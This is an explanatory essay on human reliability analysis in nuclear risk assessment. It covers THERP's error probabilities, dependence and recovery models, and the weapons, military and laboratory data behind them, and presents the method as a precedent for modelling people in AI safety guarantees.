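# Human reliability analysis as a precedent for putting probabilities on people in AI safety guarantees

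## What is human reliability analysis, and what is it for?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for predicting human error in work where an error can lead to an accident. An analyst takes a defined task, such as opening a valve within half an hour of a pipe break, and estimates the probability that the people responsible for it will fail. This human error probability (HEP) is one of many inputs to a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the failure probabilities of equipment and people to estimate how often a whole system will fail badly. Most of the methods come from the nuclear industry, but *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) also lists uses in the car industry, oil production and air traffic control.

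Severe accidents are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency by counting them, so engineers calculate it instead. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had this problem in the 1970s. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) reported that commercial plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which left no accidents from which to work out a rate. The study team had to build an estimate from the failure rates of the equipment and of the people who operated and maintained it.

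AI safety researchers now face the same problem. A mathematical guarantee about an AI system holds relative to a world model, which is a formal description of the system's surroundings. If those surroundings include people, the description has to include some model of what they will do.

### A small event tree

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) divides risk into three parts: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what happens if it does. Analysts begin with an initiating event, a disturbance that the plant must respond to. They then draw an event tree, which sets out the responses in order and branches wherever a system or a person may succeed or fail. For a complicated system, they also draw a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to combinations of failed components, and use it to calculate the probability for that system's branch.

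A cooling pipe in a hypothetical reactor breaks about once in 1,000 years (all numbers in this example are illustrative). An emergency pump should then start automatically and inject water from a storage tank, but it fails one time in 1,000. After 20 or 30 minutes the tank runs low, and an operator must open valves so that the pump draws on water that has collected at the bottom of the reactor building. The operator fails to do this one time in 100. The core stays cool only if both the pump and the operator succeed.

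| After the pipe break | Probability | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump works, operator opens the valves | 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.98901 | 0.00098901 | Core stays cool |
| Pump works, operator does not open them | 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999 | 0.00000999 | Core damage |
| Pump fails | 0.001 | 0.000001 | Core damage |

Each path's frequency is its probability multiplied by the frequency of the pipe break, 0.001 per year. The frequencies of the two damaging paths add up to 0.00001099 per year, or about once in 91,000 years of operation. Unlike a probability, a frequency has a unit (here, events per year). The NRC stresses this distinction in its 2013 glossary of risk terms because people often use the two words interchangeably. A real PRA sums thousands of such paths and reports a spread of values for each outcome because the inputs are uncertain.

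An analyst who leaves the operator out of this tree has in effect set the HEP to 0. The estimate falls to one in a million per year, eleven times lower, and the plant's owner would conclude that only the pump is worth improving. In the full calculation, the operator accounts for 91 per cent of the damage frequency, and halving the HEP cuts the total by 45 per cent, compared with less than 5 per cent for halving the pump's failure probability. If the analyst instead sets the HEP to 1, every pipe break ends in core damage, the estimate rises to one in 1,000 per year, and improving the pump no longer changes it.

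Analysts do set an event's probability to 0 or 1 to test how much the event matters. The NRC glossary defines Fussell-Vesely importance as the fraction of the risk that disappears when the probability is 0, and risk achievement worth as the increase in risk when it is 1. For the operator above, the first is about 0.91 and the second, as a ratio, is about 91. A deliberately pessimistic HEP may also be good enough for a limited decision. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) accepts this, but warns that analysts who use a pessimistic value to avoid studying a task may miss weaknesses in how a plant is run.

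The operator's task in the example has a real counterpart. The NRC's *Failure Data* (1975), the appendix on failure rates in the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), works through almost the same action at a pressurised water reactor. The analysts put the basic error rate thirty minutes after a loss of coolant at about 0.1. They then allowed for at least three people being in the control room by then, each of whom would have to overlook the need to act. They separately considered how likely the crew was to operate the wrong pair of switches, because another row close by held five switches of identical shape and size.

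### The basic terms

The operator's branch of the tree represents a human failure event (HFE), which the NRC glossary defines as a basic event in which a component, system or function fails or becomes unavailable because of human inaction or inappropriate action. The HEP is the probability assigned to that event. Failing to open the valves would be an error of omission (leaving out a required action), while turning the wrong switches would be an error of commission (taking a wrong action). Errors of commission are harder to model because procedures list the actions people should take, but not the ones they might take instead. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, note that analysts only occasionally consider acts outside the scope of the procedures.

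The definitions also leave out deliberate harm, so an HEP does not cover sabotage. The NRC glossary excludes malevolent behaviour from human error, and Bell and Swain assume that all staff do what they believe is best for the plant, even when they knowingly depart from a procedure.

Specialists have not agreed on how much behaviour an HFE should cover. Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022), in *The Human Failure event*, trace the term to work done some twenty years after the first full HRA method, and find that later methods apply it at different levels. In some methods it means failing at a whole objective, such as diagnosing the accident, while in others it can mean failing at a single task, such as reading one gauge. Two analysts who divide the same accident differently are therefore estimating the probabilities of different things.

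A performance shaping factor (PSF) is a circumstance that raises or lowers an error probability, such as stress, training, available time or the layout of a control panel. In the WASH-1400 appendix, for example, NRC analysts judged the operators' training for normal running to be outstanding and assumed low error rates for routine work. But when they asked operators to talk through an emergency, the operators did not always seem sure where the relevant switches and displays were. The written emergency procedures were also badly printed and poorly indexed. The analysts so assigned much higher error rates to actions soon after a major accident.

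Dependence is the degree to which one error makes a later error, or a checker's error, more likely. It can matter more than the basic error rates, because safety systems rely on duplication, and duplication protects much less when the same lapse can defeat both copies. WASH-1400 called dependence "coupling" and illustrated it with two valves in a containment spray system. For a periodic test, an operator had to unlock and open one valve, test that part of the system, and close and lock the valve before moving on to the other. WASH-1400 put the probability of forgetting to reclose a single valve at 0.01. The probability of leaving both valves open would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 if the two lapses were independent, but 0.01 if the first always led to the second.

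The analysts expected most operators to follow the procedure, but thought a few would, for convenience, open both valves at the start and reclose both at the end. They therefore took the geometric mean of the two limits, √(0.01 × 0.0001) = 0.001. The result is ten times the figure for independent errors, and the increase is based on the analysts' judgment about operators' habits.

Recovery means noticing and correcting an error before it does harm. An operator who opens the wrong valve may see that the flow meter has not moved and try again. In the NRC appendix, the credit for recovery depends on how noticeable the evidence of the error is. An error that sets off an immediate alarm has a low probability of going uncorrected. If the only sign is a slow rise on a pressure gauge, the analysts sometimes put that probability at 0.5. They used the same figure when a colleague checked only informally,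 by watching. They gave very little credit for a signature confirming that a job was done, because signing for a frequent task tends to become perfunctory.

### The three stages of an analysis

Boring divides an HRA into modelling, identification and quantification. In the modelling stage, the analyst breaks a sequence of events into smaller units (task analysis) and decides where human failures belong in the PRA. Some of these failures come before the initiating event, as when a maintenance worker leaves a valve closed after a test and nobody discovers it until the plant needs the water. Others come afterwards, when the crew responds to the accident. The analyst looks mainly at maintenance, testing and calibration routines for evidence about the earlier failures, and mostly at the control room for evidence about the later ones.

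During identification, the analyst works out what could cause each failure and selects the relevant PSFs. There is no standard list, and Boring found that some methods use a single factor, usually the time available, while others use as many as 50. The NRC's good practice guide gives 15 as a minimum to consider. Stopping at this stage can still be useful, because the analyst can find a misleading label or an unclear procedure without estimating any probabilities.

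Quantification produces the HEP. Many methods start from a nominal HEP, the value for the task before any allowance for circumstances, and adjust it for PSFs, dependence and recovery. Others rely on structured expert judgment or simulation. HEPs range from about 1 in 100,000 for the most reliable actions to 1 for certain failure. Boring gives nominal values of around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for skilled actions. The lower limit is partly a matter of policy. In one WASH-1400 example, a technician had to make a calibration error on one rack of instruments and then fail to notice it on three more, with a probability of 0.01 for each failure. The combined probability is 1 in 100 million, but the analysts did not use any estimate below 1 in 100,000.

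In practice the stages overlap. Bell and Swain have the analyst visit the plant, walk through the tasks with the people who do them, and return to earlier steps as new information comes in. They insist that the analyst work alongside the engineers who model the equipment, because those engineers decide which human actions matter to the system and what counts as failure. Analysts can also apply the same methods after an accident, to judge whether it was a freak event or one to expect again.

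### From weapons to reactors

HRA grew out of work on the reliability of weapons in the 1950s. In November 1962, Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories led a symposium on quantifying human error at a meeting of the Human Factors Society. There he presented an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Boring describes as the first formal HRA method. Swain wanted to predict error rates in settings where nobody had measured them, while psychologists who studied people and machines at the time mostly gathered data to improve a particular design. Through the 1960s he and his colleagues collected performance data, mostly on the assembly of nuclear weapons. In 1969 he and Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory discussed applying the technique to nuclear power.

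WASH-1400 was the method's first large application. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which began in 1972 and took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars. The NRC team adopted event trees and fault trees from the Department of Defense and NASA. There was real doubt at first that these techniques could handle very rare events, because earlier applications had generally produced failure estimates so small that they contradicted common experience. The team ultimately estimated that a given reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

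Human error was a large part of that calculation. A valve that an operator has forgotten to reopen stops the water just as a jammed valve does, yet fault trees of the period often included only the jammed valve. When the team added such errors, they found systems in which human error, test and maintenance contributed far more to the probability of failure than faulty hardware did. The NRC analysts explained that human errors had larger basic probabilities than component failures, and in a number of cases dominated the result for the whole system. The human error probabilities were estimates based on limited data and a good deal of judgment, so the findings show how much the result depended on those estimates, but not whether they were accurate.

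The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 increased demand for such analyses. Swain and Henry Guttmann published the finished THERP handbook in 1983, and HRA spread through the nuclear industry worldwide. Other methods soon followed, some meant to save labour and others to fix perceived faults in THERP, such as its emphasis on omitted steps. Bell and Holroyd (2009) surveyed the field for the British safety regulator in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*. They found 72 tools and acronyms in a month's search, examined 35 in detail and judged 17 potentially useful. They reported that "second generation" methods, developed from the 1990s to take more account of context and errors of commission, still lacked empirical validation, while many older methods remained in regular use.

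## How does THERP calculate the probability of a human error?

In THERP, an analyst divides a job into small actions, looks up an error probability for each one, adjusts each for conditions at the plant, and combines the results into a single HEP. In Boring's terms, the nominal HEP comes from a table, the basic HEP includes the effect of PSFs, and the conditional HEP also accounts for dependence on earlier errors.

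Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the method in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for interim use and comment. The final version, published in 1983, put the chapters and tables in a different order. For example, the table of checkers' errors is 20-9 in the draft and 20-22 in the final version. All the table values below are from the final version, as Bell and Swain apply it in their companion guide. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, still included the tables in an NRC training course.

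In one of Bell and Swain's exercises, an operator tests an emergency cooling pump once a month. The operator isolates the pump from the cooling system, opens a recirculation valve by hand, runs the pump for 15 minutes, and then closes the valve and returns the other controls to normal. If the operator forgets to close the valve, the pump will not be available in an accident. In the original exercise, a supervisor signs the test form without looking at the valve, and the analysts do not count the signature as a check. Suppose the plant now sends a second person to check the valve. The analyst needs the probability that the operator leaves the valve open and the checker misses it.

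### Listing the possible errors

The analyst starts with a task analysis, a table of every step in the job. For each step, the table lists the equipment, the required action, the signal that shows whether the action worked, the location, and the errors that someone could plausibly make. To fill it in, the analyst questions an operator until the analyst could almost do the job alone. The analyst also needs to know how the plant uses particular words. At the plant in Bell and Swain's main example, which follows a crew's response to a small coolant leak, "verify" meant to check a piece of equipment and correct it if necessary.

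The layout of the equipment determines many of the entries. In the leak example, an operator must adjust four valves from a control panel. Coloured tape marks off their switches as a group, so the analysts ruled out choosing the wrong group. But a similar switch is right beside the fourth one, so they included the error of turning that switch instead. They did not examine what the wrong switch would do to the plant, which is typical of how THERP handles errors of commission.

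For the recirculation valve, the only error on the list is forgetting to close it. The valve is easy to identify, has a position indicator and does not stick. In Bell and Swain's second version of the exercise, the valve has an unclear label, sticks and lacks an indicator, and the other controls are easy to confuse. This raises the number of possible errors in restoring the system from three to ten, and the total probability of failure from about 0.01 to 0.03.

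If an analyst is unsure whether an error belongs on the list, Bell and Swain advise keeping it and testing afterwards whether it affects the result.

### Drawing the HRA event tree

Next, the analyst draws the errors as an HRA event tree, which works like the event tree in a PRA except that its branches are the steps of one job. The steps normally appear in the order people perform them, and the tree forks at each one, with success on the left and failure on the right. Every probability after the first fork is conditional on the outcomes of the earlier steps along that path.

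The analyst usually first follows only the path with no errors, and treats any error as a failure of the whole job. The pump test has three restoring actions, each with an error probability of 0.003. The chance of getting all three right is 0.997 × 0.997 × 0.997, or about 0.991, so the probability of failure is about 0.009.

The checker adds a fork on the failure side of the tree, for whether the checker notices the open valve. The operator closes the valve with probability 0.997 and leaves it open with probability 0.003. The pump is unavailable only if the operator leaves the valve open and the checker does not notice.

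### Looking up the nominal HEP

The figure of 0.003 comes from the final handbook's table of omissions by people working from written procedures. Bell and Swain use these entries:

| How the operator uses the written procedure | Nominal HEP for omitting one step |
|---|---|
| Short list (up to about ten steps), no boxes to tick | 0.003 |
| Longer list, operator ticks off each step properly | 0.003 |
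| Longer list, no boxes or boxes used improperly | 0.01 |
| Operator does not use the procedure | 0.05 |

The pump test has a short list without boxes, so the first row applies. Other tables cover errors such as misreading a dial or selecting the wrong control. If no entry matches the task, the analyst uses the entry for the task that requires the most similar behaviour, even if the equipment is different. Most of the values are extrapolated from comparable tasks outside nuclear plants.

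Choosing a row can be harder than reading it, because the analyst has to know how people actually use their procedures. Bell and Swain show this with a test of a diesel generator, after which an operator must leave the machine ready to start automatically. The procedure is a long list with boxes. They assume a 0.05 chance that the operator ignores it altogether and, if the operator does use it, an even chance of not ticking the boxes properly. The probability of omitting the last step is then:

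- procedure ignored: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025
- procedure used, boxes misused: 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00475
- procedure used properly: 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.003 = 0.001425

The total is about 0.009, three times the value for an operator who follows the list as intended. The 50% chance of misusing the boxes is a default for analysts with no better information. Bell and Swain expect analysts to change it for a plant with unusually good or bad discipline.

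The nominal values are for a plant in normal operation, with an adequate working environment and management controls that are average for the industry. The staff are qualified, have at least six months in the job, are under no unusual stress and do not need protective clothing.

The tables mostly cover actions that follow a rule. The final handbook has a separate model for the probability that the control room crew as a whole fails to work out what has gone wrong in an accident. This probability depends on the time since the first clear sign of trouble.

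### The error factor and the lognormal distribution

Each nominal HEP has an error factor that expresses its uncertainty. The entry for the valve is 0.003 with an error factor of 3. Dividing 0.003 by 3 gives a lower bound of 0.001, and multiplying it by 3 gives an upper bound of 0.009. The analyst treats these bounds as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the HEP's possible values.

This calculation assumes that the HEP has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The HEP is therefore as likely to be more than three times its median as it is to be less than a third of it. This distribution suits quantities that vary by multiples and cannot fall below zero.

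The middle value, 0.003, is the median, not the mean. A lognormal distribution has a long tail of high values, which pulls the mean above the median. If EF is the error factor, the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(EF)/1.645, and the mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2). For the valve, σ is about 0.67 and the mean is 0.00375, a quarter above the median. With an error factor of 10, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. An analyst who puts medians into a PRA as if they were means will underestimate the expected accident frequency, especially where the inputs are most uncertain.

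The bounds are meant to cover differences between people and between situations that the tables do not distinguish. Bell and Swain say the bounds rest on judgment and are not statistical confidence limits.

### Adjusting for stress, skill and other conditions

The handbook gives multipliers that adjust the nominal HEP for stress and experience. Under moderately high stress, an experienced operator's HEP doubles for a step-by-step task, such as turning a switch, and rises fivefold for a dynamic task, such as watching a gauge while keeping track of several other things. Under the same stress, a novice's HEP for a step-by-step task is four times the nominal value.

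The monthly pump test is routine and the operator is experienced, so the HEP for the valve stays at 0.003. If an operator had to close the same valve during an emergency, the HEP would be 0.006 for an experienced person and 0.012 for a novice. The error factor would also increase, typically from 3 to 5.

Multipliers can compound quickly. In the leak example, one operator leaves the control room to set valves from memory while wearing protective clothing. Bell and Swain double the nominal error probability of 0.01 for stress and double it again for the clothing, which gives 0.04. They concede that other analysts might find this too pessimistic.

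Many other PSFs have no multiplier. For these, the analyst moves the HEP towards its upper bound if, for example, the plant's labels are very poor, or towards its lower bound if the plant controls its work unusually well. The analyst decides how far to move it, and for the valve can choose any value from 0.001 to 0.009.

### Adding dependence

Suppose the checker, working alone, would also have a 0.003 chance of overlooking the valve. If the two errors are independent, the probability of both is 0.003 × 0.003, or nine in a million. But the checker may trust the operator's work, or the same confusing instruction may mislead them both. The analyst therefore chooses one of five levels of dependence and replaces the second 0.003 with the conditional probability for that level. In the formulas below, p is the probability of the second error on its own.

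| Dependence | Probability of the second error after the first | Value for p = 0.003 | Probability of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.003 | 0.000009 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.053 | 0.00016 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.145 | 0.00044 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.502 | 0.0015 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.003 |

With high dependence, the checker catches only about half of the operator's errors. Both people fail about 1.5 times in a thousand, 167 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

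The formulas agree with the final handbook's rounded values for HEPs of 0.01 or less, which are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 for low, moderate and high dependence. Bell and Swain's leak example also matches the formula for high dependence. The nominal HEP for misreading a pressure chart is 0.006, and multiplying by five for a dynamic task under stress gives 0.03. A second operator with high dependence then misses the error with probability (1 + 0.03)/2 = 0.515. Multiplying 0.03 by 0.515 gives 0.01545, the figure they report.

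Each of the three middle formulas is a weighted average of complete dependence and independence. High dependence gives them equal weight, while low dependence gives complete dependence a weight of one in twenty. The second person's conditional probability of error therefore can't fall below 0.05 at the low level or 0.5 at the high level, however careful that person is. A checker ten times as reliable would lower the high-dependence result for the valve by less than 1 per cent. To reduce it substantially, the plant would need a more reliable operator or a more independent check.

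The model also applies to two actions by the same person. Suppose that an operator has to restore two valves, each with an HEP of 0.01, and that dependence is high. If the operator forgets the first valve, the probability of forgetting the second is 0.505. If the operator remembers the first, the probability is only 0.005, because under dependence one success also makes another more likely. The overall probability of forgetting the second valve is still 0.01, but the two errors are much more likely to occur together than if they were independent.

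WASH-1400 estimated a joint probability of 0.001 for errors on the two spray valves. With the same HEP of 0.01 for each valve, THERP gives 0.0006 for low dependence and 0.0015 for moderate dependence.

Analysts choose the level by judgment, and Bell and Swain say there are no fixed rules. They suggest first asking whether the two actions are unrelated, which means zero dependence, or whether one causes the other, which means complete dependence. Otherwise, the analyst chooses low if the situation is close to zero dependence, high if it is close to complete, and moderate if neither seems closer. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate how often the second person would catch the first person's error and pick the nearest level. In the leak example, the analysts judged that one control room operator, who is busy directing a colleague by telephone, would catch about half of the other's mistakes,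 so they assigned high dependence.

The model does not cover cases where one error makes the next less likely, such as when someone takes more care after making a mistake. In those cases, the analyst has to estimate the conditional probability another way. Bell and Swain also acknowledge that nobody had strictly validated the handbook's models.

### Allowing for recovery

A check by a second person is one form of recovery, and the final handbook has a separate table for such checks. Bell and Swain include one in the diesel generator exercise, where a second operator checks the start switch. They give this operator a 0.05 chance of failing to recognise that the switch is in the wrong position, because people who expect to see a correct setting tend to see one. They add a 0.01 chance that the supervisor forgets to order the check and a 0.001 chance that the second operator forgets to do it.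 The check therefore fails about 6 per cent of the time, and including it lowers the probability of leaving the generator unavailable from 0.009 to 0.00054. Bell and Swain warn that a checker would not ordinarily help this much. The result depends on the supervisor giving a direct spoken order for that one task.

If the analyst used the 0.05 from this table for the recirculation valve, the probability of both errors would be 0.003 × 0.05 = 0.00015. This is almost the same as the result for low dependence and a tenth of the result for high dependence. The handbook offers two reasonable ways to represent the second person, and the analyst has to decide which fits how the plant carries out its checks.

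To save work, analysts usually leave most forms of recovery out of the first calculation. Including them can only lower the estimate, so an accident sequence that is unimportant without them needs no further study. In the leak example, the first calculation put the crew's failure probability at 0.082. Accounting for one alarm, which operators would miss 5 per cent of the time, reduced it to 0.073. Replacing the pressure chart with a digital display and making a graph easier to read would reduce it further, to 0.042. A plant manager could use this difference to judge how much the new displays might be worth.

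### What the tables supply and what the analyst decides

| Step | Looked up | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Nothing | Which errors are plausible |
| Nominal HEP | Median and error factor | Which entry fits the task, and how staff use procedures |
| Stress and skill | Multipliers | How stressful the task is, and whether it is dynamic |
| Other PSFs | Upper and lower bounds | How far to move the HEP |
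| Dependence | Formulas, and typical levels for a control room crew | The level for this situation |
| Recovery | Probabilities of missing an alarm or an error | Which opportunities for recovery to count |

These judgments can affect the result more than the numbers in the tables. One analyst might assume that both people at the recirculation valve follow the procedure and act independently, and get a probability of nine in a million. Another might conclude that neither uses the procedure, give each an HEP of 0.05, and assume high dependence between them. The result would then be 0.05 × 0.525, or about 0.026, which is roughly 2,900 times higher. An analyst should be able to rule out at least one of these accounts by visiting the plant, but not from the handbook alone.

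### Passing the result to the PRA

The control room part of the leak example began with 27 possible errors. The engineers who modelled the equipment found that only nine contributed to the failure they were studying. They set two more aside for a separate analysis because they were connected with the accident at Three Mile Island.

The PRA may need one HEP for the whole job or a separate one for each piece of equipment. If it needs separate HEPs, the human reliability analyst must also report any dependence between the errors, because the fault tree will otherwise treat them as independent. Bell and Swain also ask analysts to provide their event trees, sources and assumptions, so that someone else could repeat the work and reach a similar answer.

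The PRA needs the probability that the valve is open when an accident begins, which depends on both the chance that someone leaves it open after a test and how long it then stays open. This probability is the unavailability, U = p × d/T, where p is the probability of an uncorrected error, d is the average time the error lasts, and T is the time between tests. With high dependence, p for the recirculation valve is 0.0015. If nobody looks at the valve again until the next monthly test, d equals T and the unavailability is also 0.0015. Suppose instead that someone inspects the valve halfway through a 720-hour month and has a 0.05 chance of missing the error. The error then lasts 360 + 0.05 × 360 = 378 hours on average, and the unavailability entered in the fault tree is about 0.0008.

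## Where did THERP's error rates come from?

Very few of THERP's error rates came from nuclear plants, because almost nobody had recorded how often plant staff made mistakes. Swain and Guttmann extrapolated most of the rates from weapons factories, military studies, other industries and laboratory experiments, and supplied the rest from their own judgment. In their 1980 draft, they explain how they derived many of the rates, but not all.

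### The Sandia data bank

Sandia designed nuclear weapons to be highly reliable without field tests, so mistakes in design and production mattered a great deal. According to Boring, the data that Swain and his colleagues collected in the 1960s went into the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank (SHERB). Rigby (1967), who worked in Sandia's reliability division, described the bank as a card file that brought together Sandia's estimates of human error so that analysts could find a figure quickly.

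For years, weapons reliability analysts had given almost every individual action an HEP of 0.01. Swain and Guttmann thought this was often pessimistic and wanted more realistic values for other fields. Some of their values still came directly from weapons work. Years of assembly records supplied the HEP of 0.01 for failing to join an electrical connector properly, and measurement tasks in weapons plants helped them estimate calibration errors at reactors. The lowest bound in the handbook, 5 in 100,000, also came from weapons production. The lowest rate recorded there was 3 in 100,000, for errors in very small actions, such as leaving one component off a circuit board. The handbook's bound is higher because its tasks are larger.

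THERP's rate for arithmetic errors has an unusually clear origin. In a 1968 study by Rigby and Edelman, 12 experienced inspectors measured the positions of nine holes in a steel plate and did the sums by hand. They made 9 errors in 698 opportunities, a rate of 0.013. Swain and Guttmann rounded this to 0.01, with bounds of 0.005 and 0.05, and applied it to the simple calculations in calibration and maintenance. In other experiments, which put more emphasis on speed, students and naval cadets had made between 0.002 and 0.016 errors per digit.

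The draft gives no such counts for many other entries. Swain and Guttmann planned to publish data from Sandia's files in a companion volume, along with three other data banks from the 1960s that had gone out of print.

### What counted as evidence

Swain and Guttmann ranked six kinds of data by relevance to nuclear plant tasks and discussed expert opinion separately. They found that the most relevant sources generally had the least data.

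| Source | What it supplied | The authors' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Some British data, first used in WASH-1400 | Hardly any error probabilities on record |
| Plant simulators | Little so far, because operators used them mainly for training | Potentially very valuable |
| Process industries, such as refineries | Rates for similar work, some of them adjusted | Many directly applicable |
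| Other industrial and military jobs | Rates for tasks such as radar maintenance | Reliable in some areas |
| Field studies and experiments with real tasks | Workers' performance records and comparisons of techniques | Reliable, but people may behave differently during an experiment |
| Artificial laboratory tasks | Mainly the relative effects of different conditions | Precise, but often unrealistically difficult |
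| Expert opinion | Adjustments to other data, and some complete estimates | Uncertain, so the bounds had to allow for it |

American plants did report some errors to the NRC, in Licensee Event Reports. But an HEP is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities, and the reports left out errors that someone corrected in time and did not include how often staff had done the same task successfully. In 1979 Joos and colleagues divided the errors in these reports by the number of months the plants had operated. This showed which errors plants reported most often, but not the probability of an error on any one attempt.

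Laboratory studies had both figures, but experimenters often made tasks difficult so that they would get enough errors to analyse. Their error rates therefore had to be reduced, sometimes greatly, to apply to ordinary work. In 1962 Payne and Altman multiplied laboratory error rates by 0.008 to estimate rates for certain maintenance tasks, a 125-fold reduction. Such an estimate depends much more on the correction than on the original measurement. Swain and Guttmann were more willing to use laboratory results directly when they needed only a ratio, such as how much worse people perform under one condition than another.

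They usually gathered expert opinion by asking two or three people who knew the task well and pooling their answers informally. They could have used a larger panel with standard forms and statistical scaling, but preferred people who were familiar with the work and easy to reach. These opinions were the only source for many HEPs.

### Reading a meter

The handbook's HEP for misreading a meter with a needle is 0.003. Swain and Guttmann start from a 1958 study by Murrell and colleagues, in which British naval petty officers read power meters aloud. At a distance of 30 inches (76 cm), they made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, a rate of 0.024. The researchers counted an answer as an error only if it was off by more than one in the last digit.

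Swain and Guttmann thought this standard was too strict, because control room meters are usually accurate only to within 3 per cent of full scale. In a 1970 experiment, Guttmann and Finley found that doubling the permitted error, from one-tenth to two-tenths of a scale division, reduced the error rate more than tenfold. Dividing the naval error rate by ten gives 0.0024. Swain and Guttmann settled on 0.003, partly because operators sometimes read meters from further away.

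They had already used 0.003 in WASH-1400, so the calculation supports an existing figure but does not show that the figure came from the naval data. The calculation also assumes that a wider tolerance would have helped the petty officers as much as it helped the subjects of a different experiment.

The HEP for digital displays needed a similar adjustment. In a 1963 experiment, people reading four-digit clocks made 4 errors in 800 trials, a rate of 0.005, but these included errors in remembering and writing down the number. Swain and Guttmann judged that people would misread the display itself no more than once in 1,000 readings.

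### Forgetting a valve

The HEP for leaving the recirculation valve open after the pump test is also 0.003, but its origin is less well documented. Swain and Guttmann say their basic rate for omitting a step comes from industrial experience, inspection records, and field studies in military and industrial settings. They do not give the counts. They then raised or lowered the rate for particular valve tasks based on their judgment of the relevant PSFs.

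They also used 0.003 as a standard estimate for many other errors, such as leaving an item out of a written procedure or writing it incorrectly. They took an older data bank's estimate of 0.002 for choosing the wrong switch from a row of identical ones, and raised it to 0.003 because operators in a typical plant found it hard to tell which control did what. They then divided it by three for switches grouped by function, and divided the result by two for panels with lines showing how the equipment connects.

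Because so many entries depend on one standard estimate, their errors are probably correlated. If 0.003 is too low for nuclear plants in general, an analyst who combines ten such entries will underestimate all ten, and the errors will not cancel out.

The rates for ignoring or misusing a procedure, which tripled the HEP in the diesel generator example, have even less support. Swain and Guttmann say no objective data support these rates, which they based on experience at a number of industrial sites. Some reviewers of the draft thought even a 0.5 chance of misusing a checklist was too optimistic.

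### Errors under extreme stress

Swain and Guttmann give a human error probability (HEP) of 0.25 for work under extremely high stress, such as the response to a large pipe break. No plant had ever had such an accident, so they relied on two sets of military research.

The first was Ronan's 1953 study of aircrews who had survived emergencies in the B-50, a propeller-driven bomber. Interviewers asked crew members to describe critical incidents, meaning actions that had made a significant difference to the outcome, for better or worse. Swain and Guttmann used the reports of 153 aircraft commanders, who averaged 2,971 flying hours. The commanders described 2,450 critical incidents in 28 kinds of emergency. In 360 of these incidents (15 per cent), the action had failed to help or had made things worse.

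The second source was a series of experiments in the early 1960s in which Berkun and colleagues led soldiers to believe they were in real danger. In one, passengers on an apparently failing aircraft had to fill in forms before the crash landing they expected in the sea. Five of the 20 saw through the deception. The other 15 had an error rate of 0.59 on the second form, compared with 0.37 for a control group on an ordinary flight.

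In another experiment, soldiers had to repair a radio to call for help while artillery shells seemed to land closer and closer. Their error rate was 0.595, compared with 0.395 for the control group, and 8 of the 24 panicked and fled. When the experimenters replaced the shells with a supposed radiation accident or forest fire, the danger had no statistically significant effect on performance.

Swain and Guttmann reasoned that reactor operators would do worse than the aircrews, who practised for emergencies far more often, so the operators' human error probability (HEP) should be above 0.15. But operators had at least trained for accidents, so they should do better than raw recruits under shellfire, for whom Swain and Guttmann used 0.33. They chose 0.25, close to the midpoint.

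Neither limit is a good measure of the probability of error. Ronan's 15 per cent is a share of the actions that commanders remembered as important, and nobody knows how many actions they took in total. The figure also leaves out crews who died. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged both problems. The 0.33 equals the share of soldiers who fled, although the measured error rate on the repair task was much higher. If Swain and Guttmann had used 0.595 as the upper limit, the midpoint would have been 0.37. They also had to assume that a reactor accident would be about as stressful as the military emergencies, though they thought it might be less stressful. They called the lack of better data regrettable.

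They set the bounds at 0.03 and 0.75. The lower bound is ten times their standard estimate of 0.003, and the upper bound is a judgment.

The HEP also changes with time after a large pipe break. Swain and Guttmann expected operators to disbelieve their instruments at first, and thought they might do nothing for at least a minute. They estimated an HEP of 0.9 after five minutes, 0.1 after half an hour and 0.01 after several hours, provided that the automatic safety systems worked. If those systems failed, the HEP would stay at 0.25 for as long as the extreme stress lasted. They call these estimates speculative, but they are the source of WASH-1400's error rate of 0.1 for switching to a new water supply.

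Swain and Guttmann also used their judgment to set the multipliers of two and five for moderately high stress, because they could find no objective data. Later methods that build on THERP, including SPAR-H, therefore started with weak evidence about stress.

Another rule doubles the HEP with each further attempt when people must act quickly and their first attempt fails. An HEP of 0.2 therefore rises to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1, which means certain failure. Swain proposed this rule in 1963, and later studies of naval pilots making repeated attempts to land on aircraft carriers found a similar pattern. Swain and Guttmann also considered halving the HEP after a mistake under normal conditions, when people might take more care. They left this out of their analyses because it could make the results too optimistic.

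### Setting the uncertainty bounds

Swain and Guttmann began with the differences between workers. The psychologist David Wechsler had compared people in many jobs. Leaving out the most extreme cases, he found that the fastest workers usually produced no more than three times as much as the slowest. For typists, the ratio was about two to one. But he warned that the comparison could be misleading for errors.

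In 1962 L. W. Rook of Sandia checked this against six months of defect records from a large electronics factory. The ratio between workers was again about two to one. Rook suggested that factories where quality matters get rid of workers who cause many defects and promote those who cause few.

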